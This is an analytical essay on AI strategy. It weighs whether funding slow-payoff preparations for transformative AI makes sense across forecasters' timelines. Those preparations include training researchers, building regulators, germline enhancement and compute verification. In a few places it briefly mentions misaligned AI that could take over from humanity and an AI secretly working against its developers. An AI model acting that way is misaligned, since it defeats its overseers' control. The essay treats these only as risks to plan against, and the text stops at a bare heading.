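# Slow-payoff investments and the chance that transformative AI arrives late

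## What slow-payoff investments are and how likely they are to finish in time

Slow-payoff investments are ways of preparing for advanced artificial intelligence that yield little for at least five years and much afterwards. Examples include training safety researchers from scratch and building a regulator. People who plan for advanced AI disagree about how much of this work should be funded now, and much of their disagreement is about when the work will become usable and when AI will change the world so much that the work comes too late to help.

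The deadline for these investments is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued aims its makers never intended), that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because plans that pay off after it are likely to be seriously disrupted. His examples could happen years apart, and people will probably argue over whether each has happened, so any date for transformative AI is somewhat imprecise even if everyone agrees on the evidence.

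A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the year transformative AI arrives. Arrival before about 2030 counts as early, and arrival in the 2040s or later counts as late. An investment's lag is the number of years from its start to a usable result. Its chance of finishing in time is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of the lag.

### The four investments

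Funding for researchers pays for doctoral places, fellowships, salaries and supervisors' time. It produces people who can run their own research on AI safety or governance and later train others. Someone who moves from a neighbouring subject may be useful in about three years, while someone who starts by doing a doctorate needs closer to six. A small field can grow a lot. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

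A government that builds a regulator or a scientific body pays for staff, laboratories, testing methods and legal powers. Either organisation can then examine an AI system independently of the company that made it, and a regulator can also enforce a refusal. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for the risks of automated AI research and on the technical capacity for verification. An institute can start testing soon after it opens, but the law, expertise and reputation behind a binding decision take longer to develop, and ten years is a reasonable round figure.

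The slowest form of human intelligence enhancement is germline enhancement, which means choosing or changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the resulting people have higher expected intelligence. Funders would pay for genetic research, reproductive technology and safety trials, hoping that some of these people, as adults, could solve problems that today's researchers cannot. Much of the delay is serial work, whose steps must follow one another, so extra money or people cannot shorten it much. For example, a child conceived next year will not be doing research for two decades or more. A lag of twenty-five years is optimistic because it leaves little time for the technology to mature first.

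Compute verification uses technical tools to check what AI chips and data centres are doing, so that governments can trust rules or agreements about them. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. The initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If those figures are right, money is a minor obstacle, and the delay comes from engineering, hostile testing and replacing old chips. Devices fitted to existing data centres might be ready in a few years, and mechanisms inside the chips perhaps in ten.

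### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Distributions this wide are common. Ord reproduces a set of leading estimates that the research institute Epoch AI gathered in 2023, and every one has an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced aggregate intervals running from years to centuries.

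Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines, has a wide distribution too. The version Forethought reproduces is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord breaks it down by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. He calls these the chances of transformative AI, which goes slightly beyond the forecast, since expert-level AI might take some time to change civilisation.

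Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved towards earlier dates. It concentrates on the Automated Coder, a milestone that comes before transformative AI and is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the July interview he gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research and development. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened slightly again. The group's archive listed no newer timelines update on 24 November 2026.

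The simplest version of the August method uses three numbers. It assumes that *u* − 1 grows exponentially, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that *u* is 2 today, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that *u* will be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. For *u* − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. This date is sensitive to the inputs. If *u* is only 1.2 today, the Automated Coder would arrive a year later. That value is the top of the range that the evaluation group METR found in a study, though METR suspects its figures are too low. If *u* is 2 today but *u* − 1 doubles every ten months, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030.

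The forecasters also got similar dates by extrapolating from company revenue and from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, though they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that suited their existing views. Brendan Halstead, one of the three, thought the model's output was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80% to account for unknowns. Even in a group known for short timelines, then, one forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI will not be able to replace the programmers by 2035. All of these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

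Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. He and Eli Lifland, another of the August forecasters, may not differ much about what AI will score on tests. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about how close human-level AI is. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as people who expected it later, so their track records don't settle the matter.

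*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong records, gives even later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. (The superforecasters' median was 2047.) Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This is rough, because medians of separate questions do not combine exactly.

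The definition is also demanding. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. AI could double the pace of technological progress while still failing at a few occupations, so these years are probably too late as dates for transformative AI. The panel may also underestimate near-term progress. Its experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

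On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, the median for the "first general AI system" was November 2030 in late October 2026, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the question requires a single system that passes a Turing test, shows robotic ability and scores highly on two benchmarks, so it too does not measure a change in civilisation. The site's "weakly general" question had a median of September 2027. These medians are not stable. From around the end of October 2025 to late October 2026, the median for the "first general AI system" moved from June 2033 to November 2030, and the upper quartile from June 2045 to October 2036. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none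 of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

### The chance of being in time

To value an investment against a timeline, the basic rule is a multiplication:

expected value = payoff if in time × chance of being in time

Ord gives the example of writing a book. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored that chance.

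For other lags, we can use the hazard rate, the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, an investment with a lag of *L* years finishes in time when *L* years pass without an arrival, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*L*.

| Lag | Chance of being in time, hazard 5% a year | Chance of being in time, hazard 10% a year |
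|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 86% | 73% |
| 6 years | 74% | 53% |
| 10 years | 60% | 35% |
| 25 years | 28% | 7% |

Doubling the hazard only slightly lowers a three-year project's chance of finishing in time, but it cuts a twenty-five-year project's chance to about a quarter of what it was. At a 5% hazard, the slowest investment in the table needs a payoff about three times as large as the fastest one's to match it. At a 10% hazard, it needs a payoff about ten times as large. Threefold differences in payoff between projects are not unusual, and tenfold differences are conceivable, so the table alone does not rule out slow work.

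Which column is more accurate depends on whose timeline one adopts. A project that will be ready around the end of 2036 has a 24% chance of being in time under Ord's version of Kokotajlo's distribution, and about 25% under Metaculus's forecast. With Ord's median of 2038, the chance is a little over half. Under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, it is more than 80%. Some of that spread comes from the different milestones, but most people who disagree about ten-year investments probably disagree about this probability.

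A median arrival year for transformative AI isn't enough to estimate a project's chance of finishing in time. Suppose two people both put the median twelve years away. One has a bell-curve distribution with a standard deviation of three years, while the other assumes a constant hazard of about 5.6% a year. She gives a six-year project a 98% chance of finishing in time, compared with his 71%. She gives a twenty-five-year project almost no chance, while he gives it 24%. They should therefore fund quite different projects, despite sharing a median. Relying on the median can also lead people to treat it as a deadline and fund only projects that finish before it, even though a project that finishes just after it loses only about half its value.

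The constant hazard is a simplification. Ord's figures (10% within three years, about 20% within five, half by 2038, 90% within a century) imply a hazard of about 3.5% a year at first, then around 6% until 2038, and on average less than 2% after that. Kokotajlo's distribution also implies a hazard that eventually falls. A constant hazard that matched his 24% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the start of 2037 would leave under 4% beyond twenty-five years, but he leaves 10%. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog attributes the long tail partly to slower growth, in later years, in the computing power and human labour that drive AI progress. If AI has not become transformative while those inputs were growing fastest, the wait could be long.

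The second reason is purely mathematical. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. They would give an investment with a three-year lag an 84% chance of finishing in time, compared with 83% if they assumed the average hazard of 6%. For a twenty-five-year lag, the figures are 34% and 21%, and nearly all of the 34% comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Uncertainty about the pace of AI therefore raises the estimated chance of finishing in time most for the slowest investments, and anyone who replaces that uncertainty with a best guess will undervalue them.

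### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts success in 2029 and success in 2049 as equally valuable, but they may not be. Leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time, could be higher for early arrival, when fewer people have prepared and each one matters more. Ord grants that the present neglect of AI safety and governance is sometimes a bigger reason to do direct work now than the risk that slower work finishes too late. A fuller calculation would multiply the probability of each possible arrival year by the good the investment would do in that case, then add up the results.

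The rule also compares starting now with never starting, but the real alternative is often deferral, which means leaving the task to future people or more capable AI. At a hazard of 5%, a ten-year project has a 60% chance of finishing in time if it starts today and a 46% chance if it starts in five years. Starting now instead of in five years therefore raises the chance by 14 percentage points, rather than 60. The gain is smaller still if AI systems below the transformative threshold can compress ten years of work into one, but it doesn't shrink in this way if the work is serial and they can't speed it up.

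Slow investments can pay off partly before they finish. A doctoral student publishes before graduating, and a young regulator can demand documents long before it could win a case in court. Some results would also keep part of their value after transformative AI arrives. Both help slow investments, but many investments produce value only until AI arrives, which can hurt slow ones. At an annual hazard of 5%, the average wait for transformative AI is twenty years, and someone who begins ten years of training can expect about twelve useful years afterward, ignoring retirement and counting cases where AI arrives first as zero. At 10%, that falls to three and a half years, a proportionally much steeper drop than the table's fall from 60% to 35%.

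## The case for concentrating on early arrival

People can argue for concentrating on early arrival even if they accept a wide distribution over arrival years and don't think early arrival is the most likely outcome. They argue that leverage is much higher if AI comes soon, so the next few years deserve more effort than the probability of early arrival alone would justify. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took this position in a comment under Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He agreed with many of the essay's points but thought that most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on short timelines anyway. He also gave early arrival a fairly high probability, putting the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

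### Why effort might do more good if AI comes soon

If transformative AI arrives in 2029, most of the people who will have prepared for it are probably preparing already. By 2045, many others will have joined them, and today's projects will have had time to produce results. One more person starting today would therefore make a bigger difference to an arrival in 2029 than to one in 2045. Levin (2026) calls this the neglectedness argument in *Timelines to what?*, drawing on Greenblatt, and expects the people who join later to include world leaders.

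How much bigger depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, worked this out for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose someone has so little idea how hard AI safety is that they think it equally likely to need 100 to 1,000 years of researchers' time, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000. Within that range, each tenfold increase in total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of the total, *x*, and one extra year of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. If people will do ten times as much work before a late arrival as before an early one, an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much in the late case.

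A tenfold difference is easy to reach. Even if the field never grows, twenty years of work adds up to four times as much as five years. If researchers do 10% more each year, the ratio is about nine, and if they do 25% more each year, it is about forty. (These ratios ignore the work that people have already done.)

Cotton-Barratt combined this effect with two others: how likely each case is, and how relevant today's work will turn out to be when AI arrives. The comparison is

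*v*(soon) / *v*(later) = [*p*(soon) / *p*(later)] × [*n*(soon) / *n*(later)] × [*r*(later) / *r*(soon)]

where *v* is the value of an extra unit of work, *p* is the probability of the case, *n* is the relevance of today's work to it and *r* is the total work people will do on it. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and their medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early case came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought the later case more than four times as likely.

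Cotton-Barratt's numbers are out of date. He was forecasting roughly human-level AI, and "soon" meant within twenty years of 2015, while "later" meant the five decades after that. The estimates were also guesses, from eight people for the probabilities and five for each of the other ratios. Multiplying the lowest answers gives about 0.1, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. He warned that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change it substantially. The reasoning still favours concentrating on early arrival for anyone who expects the field to keep growing.

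The argument favours early arrival much less for work that makes the field grow. The calculation above assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later, but training researchers is meant to increase it. Ord had argued in 2014 that long lead times favour steering and growing the field over direct research. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model at the opposite extreme, where effort grows exponentially and anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities and how much work each problem has already received, not on the field's future size. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying the probability ratio of 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes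 work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable.

He expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, that the field should perhaps shift somewhat towards early arrival, and that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work. This supports aiming direct research at early arrival but gives little reason to stop training researchers.

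A separate argument is that we know much more about the circumstances of an early arrival than a late one. Levin says we can probably name the countries and companies that would build the AI, the techniques they would use and the political leaders in charge. Ord wants planners to take late arrival seriously too, but he largely agrees about the facts. He says an arrival in 2028 would probably involve the same US president, major companies and main technologies as today, while by 2035 all of these could have changed. Greenblatt adds that people may think better about a concrete, nearby problem than about a distant one.

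This argument applies more strongly to some slow investments than to others. Levin notes that research aimed at late arrival has to speculate about circumstances that may be very different from today's, whereas a degree is useful in many of them. By the same reasoning, designing a verification mechanism for the chips of 2040 takes more guesswork than training a capable researcher or raising a population's expected intelligence.

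Greenblatt also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that effort usually does more good where the danger is greater. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, explains why optimists in particular might accept this. They expect AI to go well overall, but may think much of the remaining danger comes from unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of later arrival, with a 2% risk. Early arrival then accounts for 4 of the 5.6 percentage points of total risk, or about 70%.

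Pessimists can reach the opposite conclusion. If early arrival almost guarantees disaster, effort spent on it may be wasted, and it is better to prepare for cases where success is possible. One possible model is a logistic curve, on which a unit of effort changes the probability of disaster in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk before the effort, so the effect is largest when *p* is 50%. If the risk is 20% for early arrival and 2% for late, effort changes the probability about eight times as much in the early case. If the risks are 95% and 50%, the change is about five times as large in the late case. So two people can agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about where to work, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is in general. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that neglect and takeover risk are important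 but weighs them against considerations that favour later arrival.

### Whether to take a master's degree

Levin uses an example to show how leverage can change a decision. Someone is choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy, which would run from January 2027 to December 2028. She would have no impact while studying. Afterwards, she would have 40% more impact each year than she would have had without the degree, until the end of 2036, when the rest of her CV would matter more.

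If she treats a median arrival date of late 2033 as a deadline, the two options are equal, since seven years at normal impact equal five years at 1.4 times normal impact after the degree. If she uses a probability distribution instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead. But Levin thinks the timing of the most important decisions about AI matters, rather than the arrival of transformative AI. People will make some of those decisions before AI becomes transformative and others, such as how to use it, afterwards.

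In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of decision importance over time, with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after that. These dates are later than his forecasts of AI capabilities. He gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by about March 2031, yet he puts 60% of decision importance after 2032. On this view, a slow investment could still be useful even if it pays off after transformative AI arrives.

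Levin then adjusts for leverage, counting effort three times as heavily before 2029 and a third as heavily after 2036. The adjusted weights are each share times its multiplier, rescaled to total 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted weight | Yearly impact without degree | Yearly impact with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
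| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 | 1 |

If the periods are weighted by decision importance alone, the student loses 15 points by missing the years before 2029 and gains 18, which is 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods. The degree therefore gives her a net gain of three points. With the adjusted weights, she loses 44 points and gains about 17, which is 40% of 43, for a net loss of about 27 points.

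The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the result, because the degree makes no difference by then. The result flips once her leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times her leverage in the following eight years (since 1.2 × 15 = 18). If the degree's benefit never faded and effort after 2036 counted in full, the threshold would be about 2.3, still below Levin's figure of 3.

The threshold is low partly because the degree was only slightly the better option. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her yearly impact to break even, and an investment that tripled her impact would be clearly worthwhile. The example is therefore a good argument against slow investments with modest payoffs, but a much weaker one against those with large payoffs.

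Little evidence supports the multipliers. Levin adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by "CG" (presumably Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Levin says they may be totally wrong, but finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. A multiplier below 3 could still justify skipping this degree, but someone who thinks leverage is the same in both periods has no reason to skip it.

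Even if we accept the multipliers, they don't justify ignoring late arrival. The adjusted weights still put 56% on the years after 2028, including 32% on 2033 onwards. Levin, who is on leave from a master's and probably won't return, explicitly doesn't rule out degrees or other longer-term investments.

### Whether work for late arrival can wait

Another argument for concentrating on early arrival doesn't depend on any estimate of leverage. Suppose a funder can pay for one project now and another in five years. One project is useful only if AI arrives early, and the other only if it arrives late. If the funder starts with the early-arrival project, it will be in place if AI arrives early, and there will still be time to fund the other if AI arrives late. If the funder starts with the late-arrival project, the early-arrival project won't be funded in time to be useful. As long as the late-arrival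 project loses nothing by waiting, the funder should pay for the early one first, even if early arrival is unlikely.

Delaney makes a similar point. People who prepare for transformative AI in 2029 can draw up a new plan if it has not arrived by then, but people who prepare for 2045 have no time to do so if it arrives in 2028.

Greenblatt goes further and says that they may not need much of a new plan. He expects work focused on short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones in most areas, without doing much harm there, and work focused on long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. Some cases fit this pattern. Better methods for detecting deception in AI systems could be useful in both 2029 and 2045, while a germline enhancement programme would produce no researchers by 2029. But Greenblatt states only a general expectation, without examples, so it is hard to know how far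 it extends. Methods that work on today's models may not work on their replacements, which could be very different. The same uncertainty makes research aimed at 2040 hard to plan today.

The claim that short-timeline work does little harm if AI comes late is also questionable. A company that expects AI soon may decide to build it first in order to build it safely, and so make it arrive sooner. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the AI company Anthropic. He thinks its attempt to set a good example encourages others to race. Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early arrival became too prominent, a quiet decade could damage its supporters' credibility and make it harder to win attention for late arrival, though he thought they could guard against this.

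A more basic reply is that some work aimed at late arrival does lose by waiting. Delaney says that community building and some other long-term plans need serial work that nobody can rush at the end. If AI arrives in 2045, a ten-year project can wait until 2035, but a twenty-five-year project would have had to start in 2020. If a funder waits until 2032 to be confident that AI isn't arriving early, a twenty-five-year project started then will finish in 2057. Had it started in 2027, it would have finished in 2052, and no amount of later funding can make up the five-year delay.

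The postponement argument is therefore strong for research that a larger team could do faster in the 2030s, and weak for germline enhancement. Its supporters can still argue that the slowest projects are so unlikely to be in time that a five-year delay would matter little, or that AI will eventually do the slow work. Those would be separate reasons not to do the work, and they need their own evidence.

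Training researchers does not fit neatly into these cases, because postponing other work assumes that somebody will be there to do it. Greenblatt is one of the clearest advocates of focusing on short timelines, but he also wants more of at least one slow-payoff investment. He thinks funders put too little into building a community of people who care about the long-term future, and into retreats for such people. He is also sympathetic to doing more with undergraduates and school pupils, though he is less sure about that. A school pupil who becomes interested this year is unlikely to run an independent research project before the 2030s.

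Greenblatt's main doubt about his view concerns what people do with AI if they survive its arrival. If much of the work should aim at making a good future even better, and if that work has more leverage when AI comes late, then short timelines deserve less emphasis. He currently accepts neither premise but is very uncertain about both.

Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger overall and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution. That would be early 2029 for Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord breaks it down, and around 2033 for Ord's own. The later date leaves just enough time for someone who starts a doctorate now to become an independent researcher. Following Delaney's suggestion would therefore rule out most slow investments for someone with Kokotajlo's distribution but allow several for someone with Ord's.

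### How slow investments drop out of published plans

An author who leaves a slow investment out of a plan may explain why it wouldn't pay off in time, and readers can check that explanation. If the author never mentions the investment, it is harder to tell whether they rejected the idea, overlooked it or thought it belonged elsewhere.

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) is the clearest example of excluding slow-payoff investments for stated reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines advising a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. His own median estimate for when AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027. At a minimum, he wants the company to protect its models from theft and make sure the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research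 isn't secretly working against its developers.

Hobbhahn deliberately assumes that very little else will go well, with no major scientific breakthroughs in AI safety, no major international treaties and no major legislation in the United States or Britain. He likes fundamental safety research and wants it to continue, but he gives it low priority because he thinks settling the fundamentals first is too risky when time is short. He also says that a great plan would include further layers of work that he has left out. These reasons are open to dispute, and they would be much weaker if the deadline were 2040.

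Short timelines don't always favour quick work, as Hobbhahn's discussion of security shows. He thinks companies probably can't put all of the strictest recommended measures in place within two or three years. Many of the measures companies will need when AI automates their research take a few years to develop, so they will be ready in time only if companies start before the need feels urgent.

A commenter under Hobbhahn's post proposed an alternative plan for the same short timelines, built around governments instead of companies. It includes demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials, preparing governments for emergencies and developing ways to verify compliance with domestic or international rules on AI. The commenter includes verification because they are less sure than Hobbhahn that governments will fail to act. Hobbhahn's omission of verification therefore stems as much from his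 assumptions about politics as from his timeline. Kokotajlo's support for verification hardware, despite his short timelines, is consistent with this reading.

Another response to the shortage of time is to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, which Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls on companies to do in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His three steps are independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies in democracies, and coordination between governments around the world.

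| Plan | Arrival date | Training researchers | Regulators and scientific bodies | Intelligence enhancement | Compute verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | 2027, for AI that can replace a top AI researcher | Not discussed; fundamental research has low priority, with reasons | Excluded by assumption: no major new laws | Not discussed | Not discussed; assumes no major treaties |
| Government-focused reply to Hobbhahn | Same short timelines | Not among its examples | More oversight and emergency preparation | Not among its examples | Included, as methods for verifying rules |
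| Amodei | By 2030 "almost certainly", in his 2025 forecast of genius-level AI | Not among his three steps | Wants laws, with voluntary standards in the meantime | Not among his three steps | Relies on evaluators inside companies |

Amodei wants to begin with voluntary standards while lawmakers work, because passing laws takes time and AI is moving quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei still sees a role for governments, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. The extra year or two would mostly help people who are already in the field, since even someone moving from a neighbouring subject needs about three years to become useful.

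Human intelligence enhancement is missing from all three rows, and none of the plans explains why. The omission is easy to defend in Hobbhahn's case, because no germline programme could help a company that expects to finish in 2027. But it is not evidence for or against governments or charities funding such a programme for other arrival dates. A plan for early arrival is meant to cover only that case, and it does harm only if readers mistake it for a complete plan or if nobody writes plans for the other dates.

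It is uncertain whether that has happened. Ord sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and he suspects that people in the field may now be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Some funding is organised around short timelines. Coefficient Giving, for example, has a Short Timelines Special Projects team. Levin, however, isn't sure that the field's current spread of effort is far from what the adjusted weights would imply. Neither Ord nor Levin counts how much money or labour goes to work aimed at each arrival date, which is the analysis Delaney would like to see.

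## The case for spreading effort across early and late arrival

Ord was arguing for slow-payoff work long before *Broad Timelines*. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asked whether an hour of work on a threat of human extinction, or of some equally permanent loss, does more good now or decades later. AI was only one of the risks he had in mind. He concluded that the answer depends on the kind of work.

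### Which work to do first

Ord's reason for waiting is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that a different part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have gone into policy. Someone who starts when the threat is closer is less likely to waste the effort.

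Course setting and self-improvement also favour starting early. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and, if so, redirecting it. The sooner that happens, the less work is wasted. Under self-improvement, Ord counts only lasting gains that need little upkeep, so earlier gains bring benefits for longer. A student who takes a degree at 22 has more years to use it than one who takes it at 45, and an organisation that becomes less likely to collapse benefits every year afterwards.

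Growth means spending labour now to have more of it later, by investing, raising funds or recruiting. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. The last consideration, serial depth, is that work that must be done in sequence may need an early start. Ord was least sure about this one, and the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, though they are weak evidence about germline enhancement.

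He concluded that people should build general-purpose resources first and do specific research later. Money, political influence and committed supporters are useful whatever the final steps turn out to be, so nearsightedness hardly affects them. He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now. If both guesses were right, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth a hundred hours of research. Cotton-Barratt's models, a year later, gave much smaller differences.

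Ord made exceptions for some early research. He thought a field needs it to find out whether a risk is credible, to earn academic respect and to keep supporters interested, since a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to survive. But he valued this research mainly for its effect on the field's growth and direction.

The advice also depended on having a lot of time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now about twelve years away, which leaves less time for growth to compound and makes specific research less premature than it was.

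### When a ten-year project is still the best option

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks what remains of the case for slow work when AI might arrive within a few years. Forethought published his list of projects that can pay off handsomely after a long wait:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
- writing a book
- foundational research
- completing a doctorate
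- changing career
- rising through a government or a large organisation
- training students in AI safety or governance

He accepts that quicker options would beat most of these if only the next three years counted.

Ord's main example of a large payoff is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined in seventeen years, and Ord estimates that its impact has been thousands of times what his own donations would have achieved. This example shows that such payoffs are possible, but not how common they are, because it leaves out the organisations that failed.

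Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines. Under his own forecast, a one-year project has more than a 95% chance of being in time, a five-year project about 80%, and a ten-year project a little under 60%. The five-year project therefore has to be about 1.2 times as good as the one-year project, and the ten-year project about 1.7 times as good. Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so if timing were the only problem, slow projects would remain the best option more than half the time.

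He also allows for neglect, which makes direct work more valuable now. If early effort counts three times as much, as in Levin's example, the thresholds rise to about 3.6 and 5. With Kokotajlo's distribution, a ten-year project would have to be roughly four times as good even before adjusting for neglect. Half the time is therefore a reasonable guess for someone who shares Ord's timeline, but too high for someone who expects AI much sooner and thinks early effort has more leverage.

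Wiblin (2026) asked Ord about this in an interview recorded in July. According to the summary in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, and that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. That is true, but the hard part is showing that a project would have that much impact. Few people can expect a doctorate to multiply their impact by ten, though someone with a real chance of founding a field or becoming a senior official might expect a gain that large.

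Some projects also become possible only if AI comes late. Ord told Wiblin that there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to the American companies if AI arrives in two years, but that it could be the most important thing to do if there are ten. In the essay he says public opinion could change just as much, and that double-digit unemployment in 2035 might make politicians willing to pass rules that look hopeless today. He therefore wants people to be more open to plans that wouldn't work in the current world, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs the companies and governments now.

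Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, and he strongly recommends that they do more. But he suspects that AI safety specialists are betting on early arrival, and thinks they may be neglecting work that takes five years or longer.

A commenter on the Forethought essay disagrees, saying that specialists put too much effort into preventing misalignment and too little into delaying AI, even though preventing misalignment is less likely to succeed the less time there is. He also says that people researching other problems almost never explain who would solve them if AI came soon. In his view, a specialist can seem to be preparing for early arrival while doing work that would succeed only if AI came late. This makes it harder to judge the current balance between early and late arrival, since a project may need more time than its stated deadline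 allows.

Ord wants the community as a whole to cover the range of possible arrival dates, but he doesn't think each person should spread their own effort across all of them. He wants people who can achieve something now to keep doing it, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years to take it. Delaney leans towards early arrival but gives similar advice. He would have staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and school pupils on later arrival, even if they all had the same forecast of when AI will arrive.

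### Whether a later arrival makes safety work more valuable

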